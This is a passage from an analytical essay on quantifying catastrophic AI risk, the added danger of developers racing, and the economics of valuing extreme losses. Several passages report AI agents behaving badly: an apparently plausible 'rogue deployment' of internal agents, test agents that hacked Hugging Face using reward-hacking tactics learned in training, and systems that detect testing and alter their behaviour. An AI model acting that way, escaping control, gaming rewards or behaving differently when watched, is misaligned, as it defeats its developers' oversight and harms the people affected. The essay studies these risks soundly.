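New evidence usually changes the probability of one or two steps. Suppose a forecaster accepts Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, and something happens that is twice as likely if step 3 is true as if it is false. The odds on step 3 go from 40 to 60 to 80 to 60, a probability of 57%. If the other steps stay the same, the overall probability rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. Even proof of step 3 would raise it only to about 13%, because the other five steps would still have to happen.

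METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, provided evidence of this kind in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and used unpublished information about how the companies were using them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself.)

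This should make step 3 look more likely, since companies had used systems that plausibly had a motive to escape their control. It also has some bearing on step 4. But doing a trillion dollars of damage would take far more than starting a minimal rogue deployment, and disempowering humanity would take more still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats extinction as needing a separate analysis from a technological accident.

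The most discussed evidence of 2026 is a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI find little sign that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that the agents were repeating tactics learned in training, where unnoticed cheating had earned rewards. OpenAI had also given the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment and had deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its products.

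Christiano draws a far more worrying conclusion. According to the introduction to his lectures, he thinks the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. If training rewards cheating that nobody notices, developers can easily end up with a system that seems successful but doesn't do what they wanted. That is evidence for step 3 whether or not the agents have anything like volition, because step 3 is about behaviour. The disabled safeguards matter more for step 4. They make the incident a weaker guide to what released products would do, though racing developers could have reasons to omit safeguards or skimp on them. Neither account offers much direct evidence about step 5, since the agents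 were not trying to take power from humanity.

How people respond to an incident is also evidence. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come before any very large one, and he doubted step 4 partly because people might learn from them. Step 4 becomes less likely than it was before the hack if developers find out why the agents behaved as they did and fix the cause, and more likely if they only patch the one test environment.

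Harms that resemble past ones are easier to quantify. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws on aviation safety and computer security, where analysts have long built quantitative models of accidents and attacks. One method is the "bow-tie" diagram, which puts an accident in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with safeguards in between. Another is the Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of connected events so that evidence about one updates the probabilities of the others.

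Suppose 200 groups attempt a certain kind of cyberattack each year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $50 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If tests suggest that help from AI would raise the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $300 million. Forecasters can take the starting figures from past records and check the forecast against the next year's attacks. The weakest step is going from a test score to a real-world success rate, which usually depends on expert judgement. A model of an AI takeover depends on the same kind of judgement at nearly every step, and there is no yearly record to check it against.

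### When the model itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure is really the probability of the event *if the argument is sound*. The theory could be mistaken, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an arithmetical slip. Allowing for this gives

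*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(sound) × *P*(catastrophe if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose a developer's model estimates the risk from a new system at 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is 90% of 0.01% (0.009%) plus 10% of 5% (0.5%), or about 0.5%. This is about fifty times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

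Making the calculation more precise would hardly help. If the model's answer fell from 0.01% to zero, the total would still be 0.5%. But reducing the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1% would lower the total to about 0.06%. This is a good reason to have outsiders check a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model was very low. METR's updated review anticipated changes to the argument that it expected Anthropic to include in the public version.

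The problem is worst for extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, the total is about 10⁻¹². That is still tiny, but far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰, and it depends entirely on the two guesses.

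Estimates like Carlsmith's are less fragile in this respect. If a 5% estimate has the same 10% chance of being wrong, the total is 4.6% if the risk in that case is 1%, and 6.5% if it is 20%. The correction can therefore lower an estimate as well as raise it, but it requires a figure for the risk if the model is wrong. That figure has to come from outside the model, such as from a survey of experts or a different model, so the total always depends partly on unaided judgement.

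### The case against using such numbers

The Breakthrough Journal essay is sceptical of the whole debate about the probability of doom. Its authors, who spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, want people to examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims". They criticise a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on whether AI could cause human extinction. By their account, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They ask why an AI that could take over so much industry unnoticed could not also make more warheads. They also think extinction is the wrong standard, since a war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable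 even if humanity survived.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives a fuller argument against the numbers. Forecasters can't work from past frequencies, because human extinction through AI is too unlike anything that has happened before. They also can't deduce the probability from a theory, because no adequate theory exists. The article concludes that such estimates aren't justified well enough for policymaking, although past disasters can still offer qualitative lessons.

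Much of this is agreed, and even Christiano calls any such figure a subjective opinion. People still disagree about whether to use the figures at all.

The best reply is that some choices can't wait. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch in 1986 although they had no large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities taken from experts' qualitative judgements, and doing nothing is one of their options. A developer deciding whether to race is in the same position. If its harm ratio is 10 and it races for an advantage worth a tenth of the prize, it is behaving as if its own racing adds less than about 1 percentage point to the risk, whether or not it writes down an estimate.

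This reply justifies using rough numbers but does not make them precise. Nobody should treat Carlsmith's 5% as a measurement when his own inputs allow anything from 1% to 40%, and a government that quoted it as one would deserve the criticism. But the demand to examine the pathways is a reason to build chains like his. Breakthrough could find the inconsistency in RAND's study only because RAND had set out its scenarios one by one, whereas someone who simply answers "5%" gives critics no steps to check.

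## Estimating how much danger racing adds

To estimate how much risk racing adds, an analyst first has to describe one future in which developers race and another in which they coordinate. Carlsmith's chain and most survey answers don't isolate that added risk.

The racing future is as hard to define as the coordinated one, because present behaviour lies between them. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that the US government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to allow. An estimate based on how developers behave today may therefore understate the danger of a full race.

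### Which dangers all developers share

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: loss of control, war and being overtaken. A race makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for alignment research and draws money and staff away from it. A race also makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety, and it encourages secrecy, so the public hears less about the risks. Loss of control would harm both sides, so the probability of catastrophe should include all of this danger.

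A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which could make war more likely. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might believe it would win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack first. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over seemingly harmless research. War is also a shared danger only if it is severe enough. A nuclear war would be ruinous for both countries and for outsiders, but a limited war might leave one side better off than the other.

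Being overtaken is part of the winner's advantage (W) rather than a shared danger, since one developer's loss is the other's gain. An analyst who also included it in the probability of catastrophe would count it twice. War can also be counted twice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, some respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Their figures for AI catastrophes may already include wars.

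### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition reduces safety. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

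A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the terms used earlier, a safe loss is W worse than a safe win and a catastrophe is 1 + C worse, so *e* = W/(1 + C). A developer with a W of 0.7 and a C of 6 has an enmity of 0.1.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

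*s* = Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader took any more care, the follower would do better by rushing past it. If the lead is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

Averaging over all the capabilities that *n* teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster:

Risk = 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ is less than *e*, and

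Risk = 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.

The quantity μ/(*n* + 1) is the average gap between the best team and the second best. The last term in the second line corrects for gaps larger than *e*, since a larger gap can't make a completely safe leader any safer.

With μ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 1 − 1/3, or 67%, for two teams and 1 − 1/6, or 83%, for five. More teams make the race closer, so the leader has less room for safety. Lower enmity reduces the risk, as these results for μ = 1 show:

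| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% |

If all the teams agreed on complete safety, the most capable one would still win and the risk would be zero. Racing therefore accounts for all the risk in the table, but only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that enough care removes the danger entirely. Suppose one in ten AI projects would end in disaster even with every precaution. The total risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 would rise from 67% to 70%, but racing would account for only 60 of those 70 percentage points.

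These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for real developers. They probably also exaggerate the danger, since the team with the highest score wins however small its margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads have a large effect on who wins. The risk also depends on what teams know. If no team knew any team's capabilities, including its own, the risk in the top row would be 50% and 80%.

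The model is more useful for comparing racing with a particular agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to it a pledge by every developer to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. This makes losing less painful, since the winner keeps less and the losers may value some of what it gives away. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 each pledge half the prize, and regard a donation to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, their enmity falls to 0.625. The risk then falls from 67% to 49%. Racing therefore adds about 17 points compared with this pledge but 67 points compared with an agreement on complete safety, so an estimate of the added risk means little without a description of the agreement.

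### When a follower deploys too early

The teams in this model choose their safety levels only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a powerful version that it barely understands, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The first state to deploy successfully wins, but a disaster ends the race and is worse for both states than losing.

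A follower deploys before the technology is safe if it strongly dislikes losing and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of working. If it only moderately dislikes losing, or is so far behind that deploying early would probably fail, it waits unless it catches up. In one numerical example from Stafford and colleagues, a follower using the best technology it has runs an 11% risk of disaster with each attempt, but once it has caught up, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1% risk. Catching up can therefore reduce the danger from a follower that would have deployed anyway, but it increases the danger from one that would have waited.

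The same model shows why an analyst can't assume that developers will behave the same way when a technology becomes safer. In an example with fairly low enmity (0.3), the states avoid their most powerful versions if deploying one has more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If safety research lowers that risk to just under 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Larger safety improvements eventually reduce the overall chance.

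This complicates Rendall and colleagues' proposal for reducing the danger without slowing anyone down. They want states to share solutions to alignment, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing should reduce the risk if the rival is already deploying its riskiest systems. But if only fear of an accident keeps the rival from deploying them, a small improvement in safety could do more harm than good.

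### What could measure the difference

Models like these can show what makes racing more or less dangerous, but estimating the size of the effect requires evidence about real developers. Conditional forecasts are the most direct source. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the chance of an AI takeover under different levels of effort to prevent it. His estimate is 7% under Plan A, in which strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety. It is about 45% under Plan D, in which a small team inside a company works on the problem with limited computing power, which is roughly how companies were behaving when he wrote. Under Plan E, which involves almost no effort, it is 75%.

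The 38-point difference between Plans A and D rests on one researcher's judgements, and it is probably larger than the effect of racing alone. The plans also differ in how much the companies care about safety. Under Plan C, for example, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on alignment, which it could do without any agreement with its rivals. A world that can negotiate Plan A may also have more capable governments, which would make it safer in other ways.

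The Forecasting Research Institute's survey provides broader evidence, but it is less direct because the survey's slow and rapid scenarios don't isolate the effect of racing. In their written answers, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policymakers and society less time to adapt. Racing also shortens that time, so the answers suggest that it adds some danger. They don't show how much safety work developers would skip to reach a given level of AI sooner.

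Another possible measure is how much companies shorten testing before a release. Suppose 5% of new systems have a serious flaw, and each week of testing finds a fifth of the flaws that remain. The chance that a company releases a flawed system is then about 0.8% after eight weeks of testing and 3.2% after two. If competition caused the cut from eight weeks to two, it added 2.4 percentage points to the chance of a flawed release.

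The weakest step is estimating how many flawed releases lead to catastrophe. If one in a hundred did, the shorter tests would add about 0.024 points of risk per release, but nobody knows whether the true figure is one in ten or one in a million. Competition may also not be the reason companies shortened their tests, since automation can make testing faster. Comparing how long the same company tests similar systems when a rival has just released something and when none has would help separate the two explanations. Weeks of testing are also an imperfect measure of safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour, so an extra week may reveal less than expected.

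Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do could also be informative. If a company promises to keep a safeguard only while its rivals have something similar, it is admitting that competition could make it less careful. This is evidence of how the company would respond to a rival, but not of how much danger dropping the safeguard would cause. The condition may not even be a sign of a race to the bottom, because conditions about rivals can make an agreement easier to join as well as easier to escape. For example, Bova and colleagues propose that the duty to donate should apply only once every competitor has signed up, so that nobody has to go first.

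Governments' statements about competitors are weaker evidence still. According to Rendall and colleagues, critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. This is consistent with rivalry leading to fewer safety rules, but people who dislike regulation for other reasons also have an incentive to make the same argument.

### The dangers of coordination

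Coordination could cause catastrophes of its own, for example by concentrating power. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because fewer competitors usually means less risk in their model. Some governance proposals would give a single international body a monopoly on advanced AI, and whoever controlled that body might be able to take over permanently. But racing can concentrate power too. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States won the race, its monopoly could empower dictators at home.

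The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides some evidence that rapid AI progress is bad for democracy whoever is in charge. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest will be authoritarian by 2040. The panel did not compare racing with coordination, and an authoritarian government is not necessarily a permanent dictatorship. The forecast is therefore a reason to include a risk of tyranny under both racing and coordination, but it provides little evidence about which risk is larger.

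A coordinated industry might also rely on safeguards that nobody has tested against more powerful systems. If every developer used the same alignment method, a hidden flaw could affect all of them at once. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success would make governments and companies complacent, just as they think the absence of nuclear war has led to complacency about nuclear deterrence. This could also happen in a race, but rivals would be more likely to use different methods.

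The most common objection is that less careful developers would catch up. A 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, which Rendall and colleagues cite, counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build AI with general human abilities, and several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. As algorithms improve, developers will need less specialised hardware, which will make them harder for inspectors to detect. If ten developers outside an agreement each had an independent 2% chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18%.

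Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of misalignment is a reason to race, because a country with a healthy lead can spend part of it on safety, as the leading company does in Greenblatt's Plan C. If he is right, racing adds less danger than it appears to. Rendall and colleagues reply that his argument depends on China not starting a war to prevent an American victory, and on the US government wanting to spend its lead on safety, which they doubt.

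All of these possibilities can go into the same calculation. The important point is to compare racing with an attempt at coordination, which might fail. Suppose the chance of losing control is 14% if developers race, 4% if they coordinate and the agreement lasts, and 16% if it collapses. A collapse could be worse than an uninterrupted race because careless developers have had time to catch up. If there is a one-in-four chance of collapse, the risk from trying to coordinate is three quarters of 4% plus a quarter of 16%, or 7%. With invented figures for the other dangers, and treating the outcomes as mutually exclusive, the comparison looks like this:

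| | Racing | Attempted coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 14% | 7% |
| Ruinous war over AI | 3% | 2% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 2% | 4% |
| Total | 19% | 13% |

Racing adds 6 percentage points. An analyst who left out dictatorship and assumed the agreement would last would compare 17% with 6% and get 11 points. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be only half as bad as the other outcomes can count half its probability, which gives a difference of 7 points.

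The table can also show how unreliable an agreement would have to be before it stopped being worthwhile on safety grounds. If the other figures stay the same, a 75% chance of collapse raises the risk of losing control under attempted coordination to 13%, the same as under racing. A critic who thinks coordination is more dangerous would have to expect a higher chance of collapse than that, or explain which of the other figures is wrong.

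## Putting a size on the harm when extreme outcomes dominate

In the last section's invented comparison, racing added 6 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Whether avoiding that increase justifies slowing down depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do. Economists usually start with what people pay to avoid small risks of death. They then have to ask whether this method still works when a few terrible cases outweigh all the others.

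### The value of a statistical life

If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not how much they would accept in exchange for certain death.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies to AI the value that US agencies place on a life when setting safety policy, which is routinely $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000), but it would protect perhaps 40 more years of life, and people could spread the cost over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrived.

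The calculation assumes that people would pay in proportion to the risk removed, which is reasonable for small risks but not for large ones. At that rate, removing 6 percentage points of risk would be worth $600,000 a person, or about seven years of output, and many people could not pay that much. The figure shows that the stakes are enormous, but it is not a reliable estimate of what people would pay.

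### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using it is worthwhile. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI once that value reaches ten times a year's consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and they should never begin using it.

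How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. With a 1% annual risk and γ = 1, Jones finds that people should use the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones calls the annual risks "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer changes with γ.

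His second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is still better than never having it.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
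| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When well-being has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies accepting only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify accepting a much larger risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years to live.

Each of these limits implies a value for the harm ratio, C. If life without AI counts as 0 and safe AI as 1, a society that is indifferent between developing AI and forgoing it at a risk *p* has a C of (1 − *p*)/*p*. A limit of 4.9% gives a C of about 19, a limit of 29% gives about 2.4, and the C of 10 in earlier examples corresponds to a limit of about 9%. Two governments could agree on every probability and still have very different harm ratios if one expects AI to cure diseases and the other only to make people richer. In a race, the ratio also depends on how much of the benefit a country would get if its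 rival won.

Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, whereas restraint usually means adopting it later. He acknowledges that waiting may be best if safety research can lower the risk. As a rough estimate, at a death rate of 1% a year, about 9.5% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. If AI halved the death rate, 4.9% would die in those years. An additional 4.6% of the population would die because of the delay, so it would save lives overall if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 4.6 percentage points. This estimate leaves out AI's other possible benefits, but a delay is still much easier to justify than giving up AI forever.

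### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that developers will build AI and calculates how much society should spend on making it safer. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the simulations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

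The baseline result is inconsistent with the paper's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and would remove only a third of the risk, yet Jones values removing all of it at about 120% of a year's GDP. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count ten years of safety spending but only one year of the consumption lost to it. If the cost of all ten years counts, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

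If we keep the other baseline values and count the full ten-year cost, spending becomes worthwhile again once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. Spending would also be worthwhile if safety work were cheaper than Jones assumes, which is quite possible, because he has no data on how much each dollar reduces the risk. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him as admitting that he cannot give the exact right number.

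### Counting future generations

The calculations so far count only people alive now. Jones also tries adding one future generation as large as today's population, with each life valued at twice the remaining life of an average American. This triples what society stands to lose and raises his baseline result from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. With the full ten-year cost, it raises the result from zero to about 2.7%.

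Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, with infinite consumption and γ = 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives, and with almost no discounting those gains become nearly unlimited. The 91% figure again depends on a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If a delay would let later generations have both safety and long lives, concern for them would be a reason to wait.

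In a chapter on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, Shulman and Thornley think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a better guide for democracies than arguments from the vast number of possible future people. Those arguments imply that governments should reduce the risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices, and they argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on that. They maintain that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do. It is also a better basis for agreement between rivals, since leaders need only care about their own citizens to accept it.

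### A developer's loss and society's loss

A company deciding whether to race has far less to lose than society does. Suppose a shortcut in testing adds 1 percentage point to the risk that everyone dies. For about 340 million Americans, that is 3.4 million expected deaths, or a loss of $34 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. A company worth $1 trillion would lose at most its whole value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. If the shortcut raised profit by $20 billion, the company would gain by taking it. Counting the lives of a thousand managers and major shareholders would add only $100 million to the company's expected loss.

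A government counts more of the harm, but if it considered only its own citizens, it would still leave out most of the world's population. The US government would leave out about 96%, and the Chinese government would leave out more than 80%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how this affects the timing of deployment when two developers would each suffer the same loss. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI is safe, deployment costs 1, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 10. A developer that counted its own loss in full would deploy if the prize were worth more than 2.2. A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until it was worth 3.3. In a winner-takes-all race, the developers would deploy at 1.1, because each would suffer the catastrophe anyway if the other caused it. So even a developer that counts its own loss in full deploys too early,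 without considering the harm to outsiders.

Jones likewise thinks AI companies' actions have huge effects on others and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, and other economists propose making developers liable for the harm.

### Heavy tails

Extinction is the worst case, but AI could also cause losses of every smaller size. To find the expected loss, an analyst has to know how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. In a Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy-tailed losses, the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is

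(*m*/*x*)*ᵃ*,

where *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* is the exponent. At *a* = 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. A lower exponent means that large losses are more common.

The worst 1% of events account for 0.01^(1 − 1/*a*) of the expected loss. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the results are:

| Exponent | Expected loss | Worst 1% starts at | Average of worst 1% | Share from worst 1% |
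|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | $4.6 million | $7 million | 5% |
| 2 | $2 million | $10 million | $20 million | 10% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | $22 million | $65 million | 22% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $66 million | $724 million | 66% |

The expected loss is infinite when the exponent is 1 or below. Larger losses become rarer too slowly to offset their size, so the average grows without limit as the analyst includes larger events.

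A short record of incidents will usually make the expected loss look too small. A record of 20 incidents has an 82% chance of containing none from the worst 1%. At an exponent of 1.1, records without one show an average loss of about $3.8 million, while the true average is $11 million. A few records include an enormous loss and overstate the average, so the errors balance out over many records. But an industry has only one record, which probably understates the loss. Records also can't include an event that leaves no survivors to record it.

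A company that has released 20 AI systems without a disaster therefore has weaker evidence of safety than it might think. Smaller incidents still help, because they show how systems fail and roughly how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, within the range seen so far. But the same exponent may not hold beyond that range, especially if more capable systems can fail in new ways.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem and the replies

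The economist Martin Weitzman argued, using climate change as his example, that this lack of information about extremes can overwhelm cost-benefit analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he drew on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He put the chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries at very roughly 5%, and of more than 20°C at 1%, if governments tightened their policies only gradually. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain", and his argument does not depend on them.

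In his model, society must learn how much future consumption might vary from a limited number of observations. If it knew the true spread, losses might follow a bell curve, with their probability falling very quickly as they get more extreme. But the true spread might be larger than the data suggest. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a distribution that looks almost the same in the middle but has heavy tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number makes them as thin as a bell curve's.

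Weitzman combines these tails with the standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable, without limit, as people approach having nothing to consume. To keep the result finite, he sets a minimum level of consumption based on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. Under his "dismal theorem", as this payment rises without limit, so does the amount people should be willing to give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption, however many observations they have. The theorem therefore depends on both uncertainty about the tail and an unlimited loss.

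Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that these conditions are limited and exclude many uncertain situations. His later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), shows that a heavy tail alone does not make the expected loss of well-being infinite. In his simplified version, an exponent sets how quickly very low consumption becomes less likely. The expected loss is finite if risk aversion is 2.5 and the exponent is 1.5, but infinite if risk aversion is 3.5 and the exponent is 1.

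Nordhaus also thinks it is a mistake to treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy civilisation. If no minimum level of consumption is set, Weitzman's assumption about well-being implies that society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus proposes treating zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

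A further objection, which matters more for AI, is that Weitzman's theorem does not include policies. Nordhaus points out that terrible outcomes affect a decision only if the decision can change them. If no defence could stop the largest asteroids, they would be irrelevant to how much to spend on defences. Likewise, the tail risk that matters to developers deciding whether to race is the part that racing adds.

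Nordhaus found that past collapses in consumption did not have tails heavy enough for the theorem to apply. This is his weakest argument, because historical records usually make heavy tails look thinner than they are. Weitzman replied that the implications were roughly similar whichever mathematics one used, and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The philosopher Dethier thinks the two economists disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities a policy should consider.

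For AI, Nordhaus is right that the loss has a limit, since only a finite number of people can die. But the expected loss can still depend heavily on the size of that limit. Suppose AI incidents cost at least $1 million each and follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.8. Without a limit, the expected loss would be infinite. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives a limit of $80 quadrillion and an expected loss of about $750 million per incident. Raising the limit tenfold to include some future people increases the expected loss to about $1.2 billion. An analyst who sets a limit is therefore making a judgement about the value of humanity's survival, and should state it.

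### The average of the worst cases

Some decision-makers want to know how bad the bad cases are, and an expected loss can hide that. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, or in some other chosen fraction. Consider two plans for releasing an AI system:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | 10% chance of $1 billion | 0.1% chance of $50 billion |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $50 million |
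| Average of the worst 1% | $1 billion | $5 billion |

Plan B has the lower expected loss, but its worst cases are five times as bad. An insurer that would go bankrupt at $2 billion would prefer Plan A. A simpler measure, value at risk, gives only the loss at which the worst 1% begins. For Plan B that loss is zero, because nothing goes wrong in 99.9% of cases, so value at risk would not reflect the danger at all.

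Conditional value at risk works poorly for catastrophes that are more likely than the chosen fraction of worst cases. In the last section's comparison, the total risk was 19% if developers raced and 13% if they tried to coordinate. In both scenarios, the worst 1% of cases are all catastrophes, so the measure would show no benefit from coordination. It is more useful for comparing severe but survivable accidents, which insurers and regulators deal with. Even there, it depends on the part of the distribution where records are least informative.

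### Limits on frequency and severity

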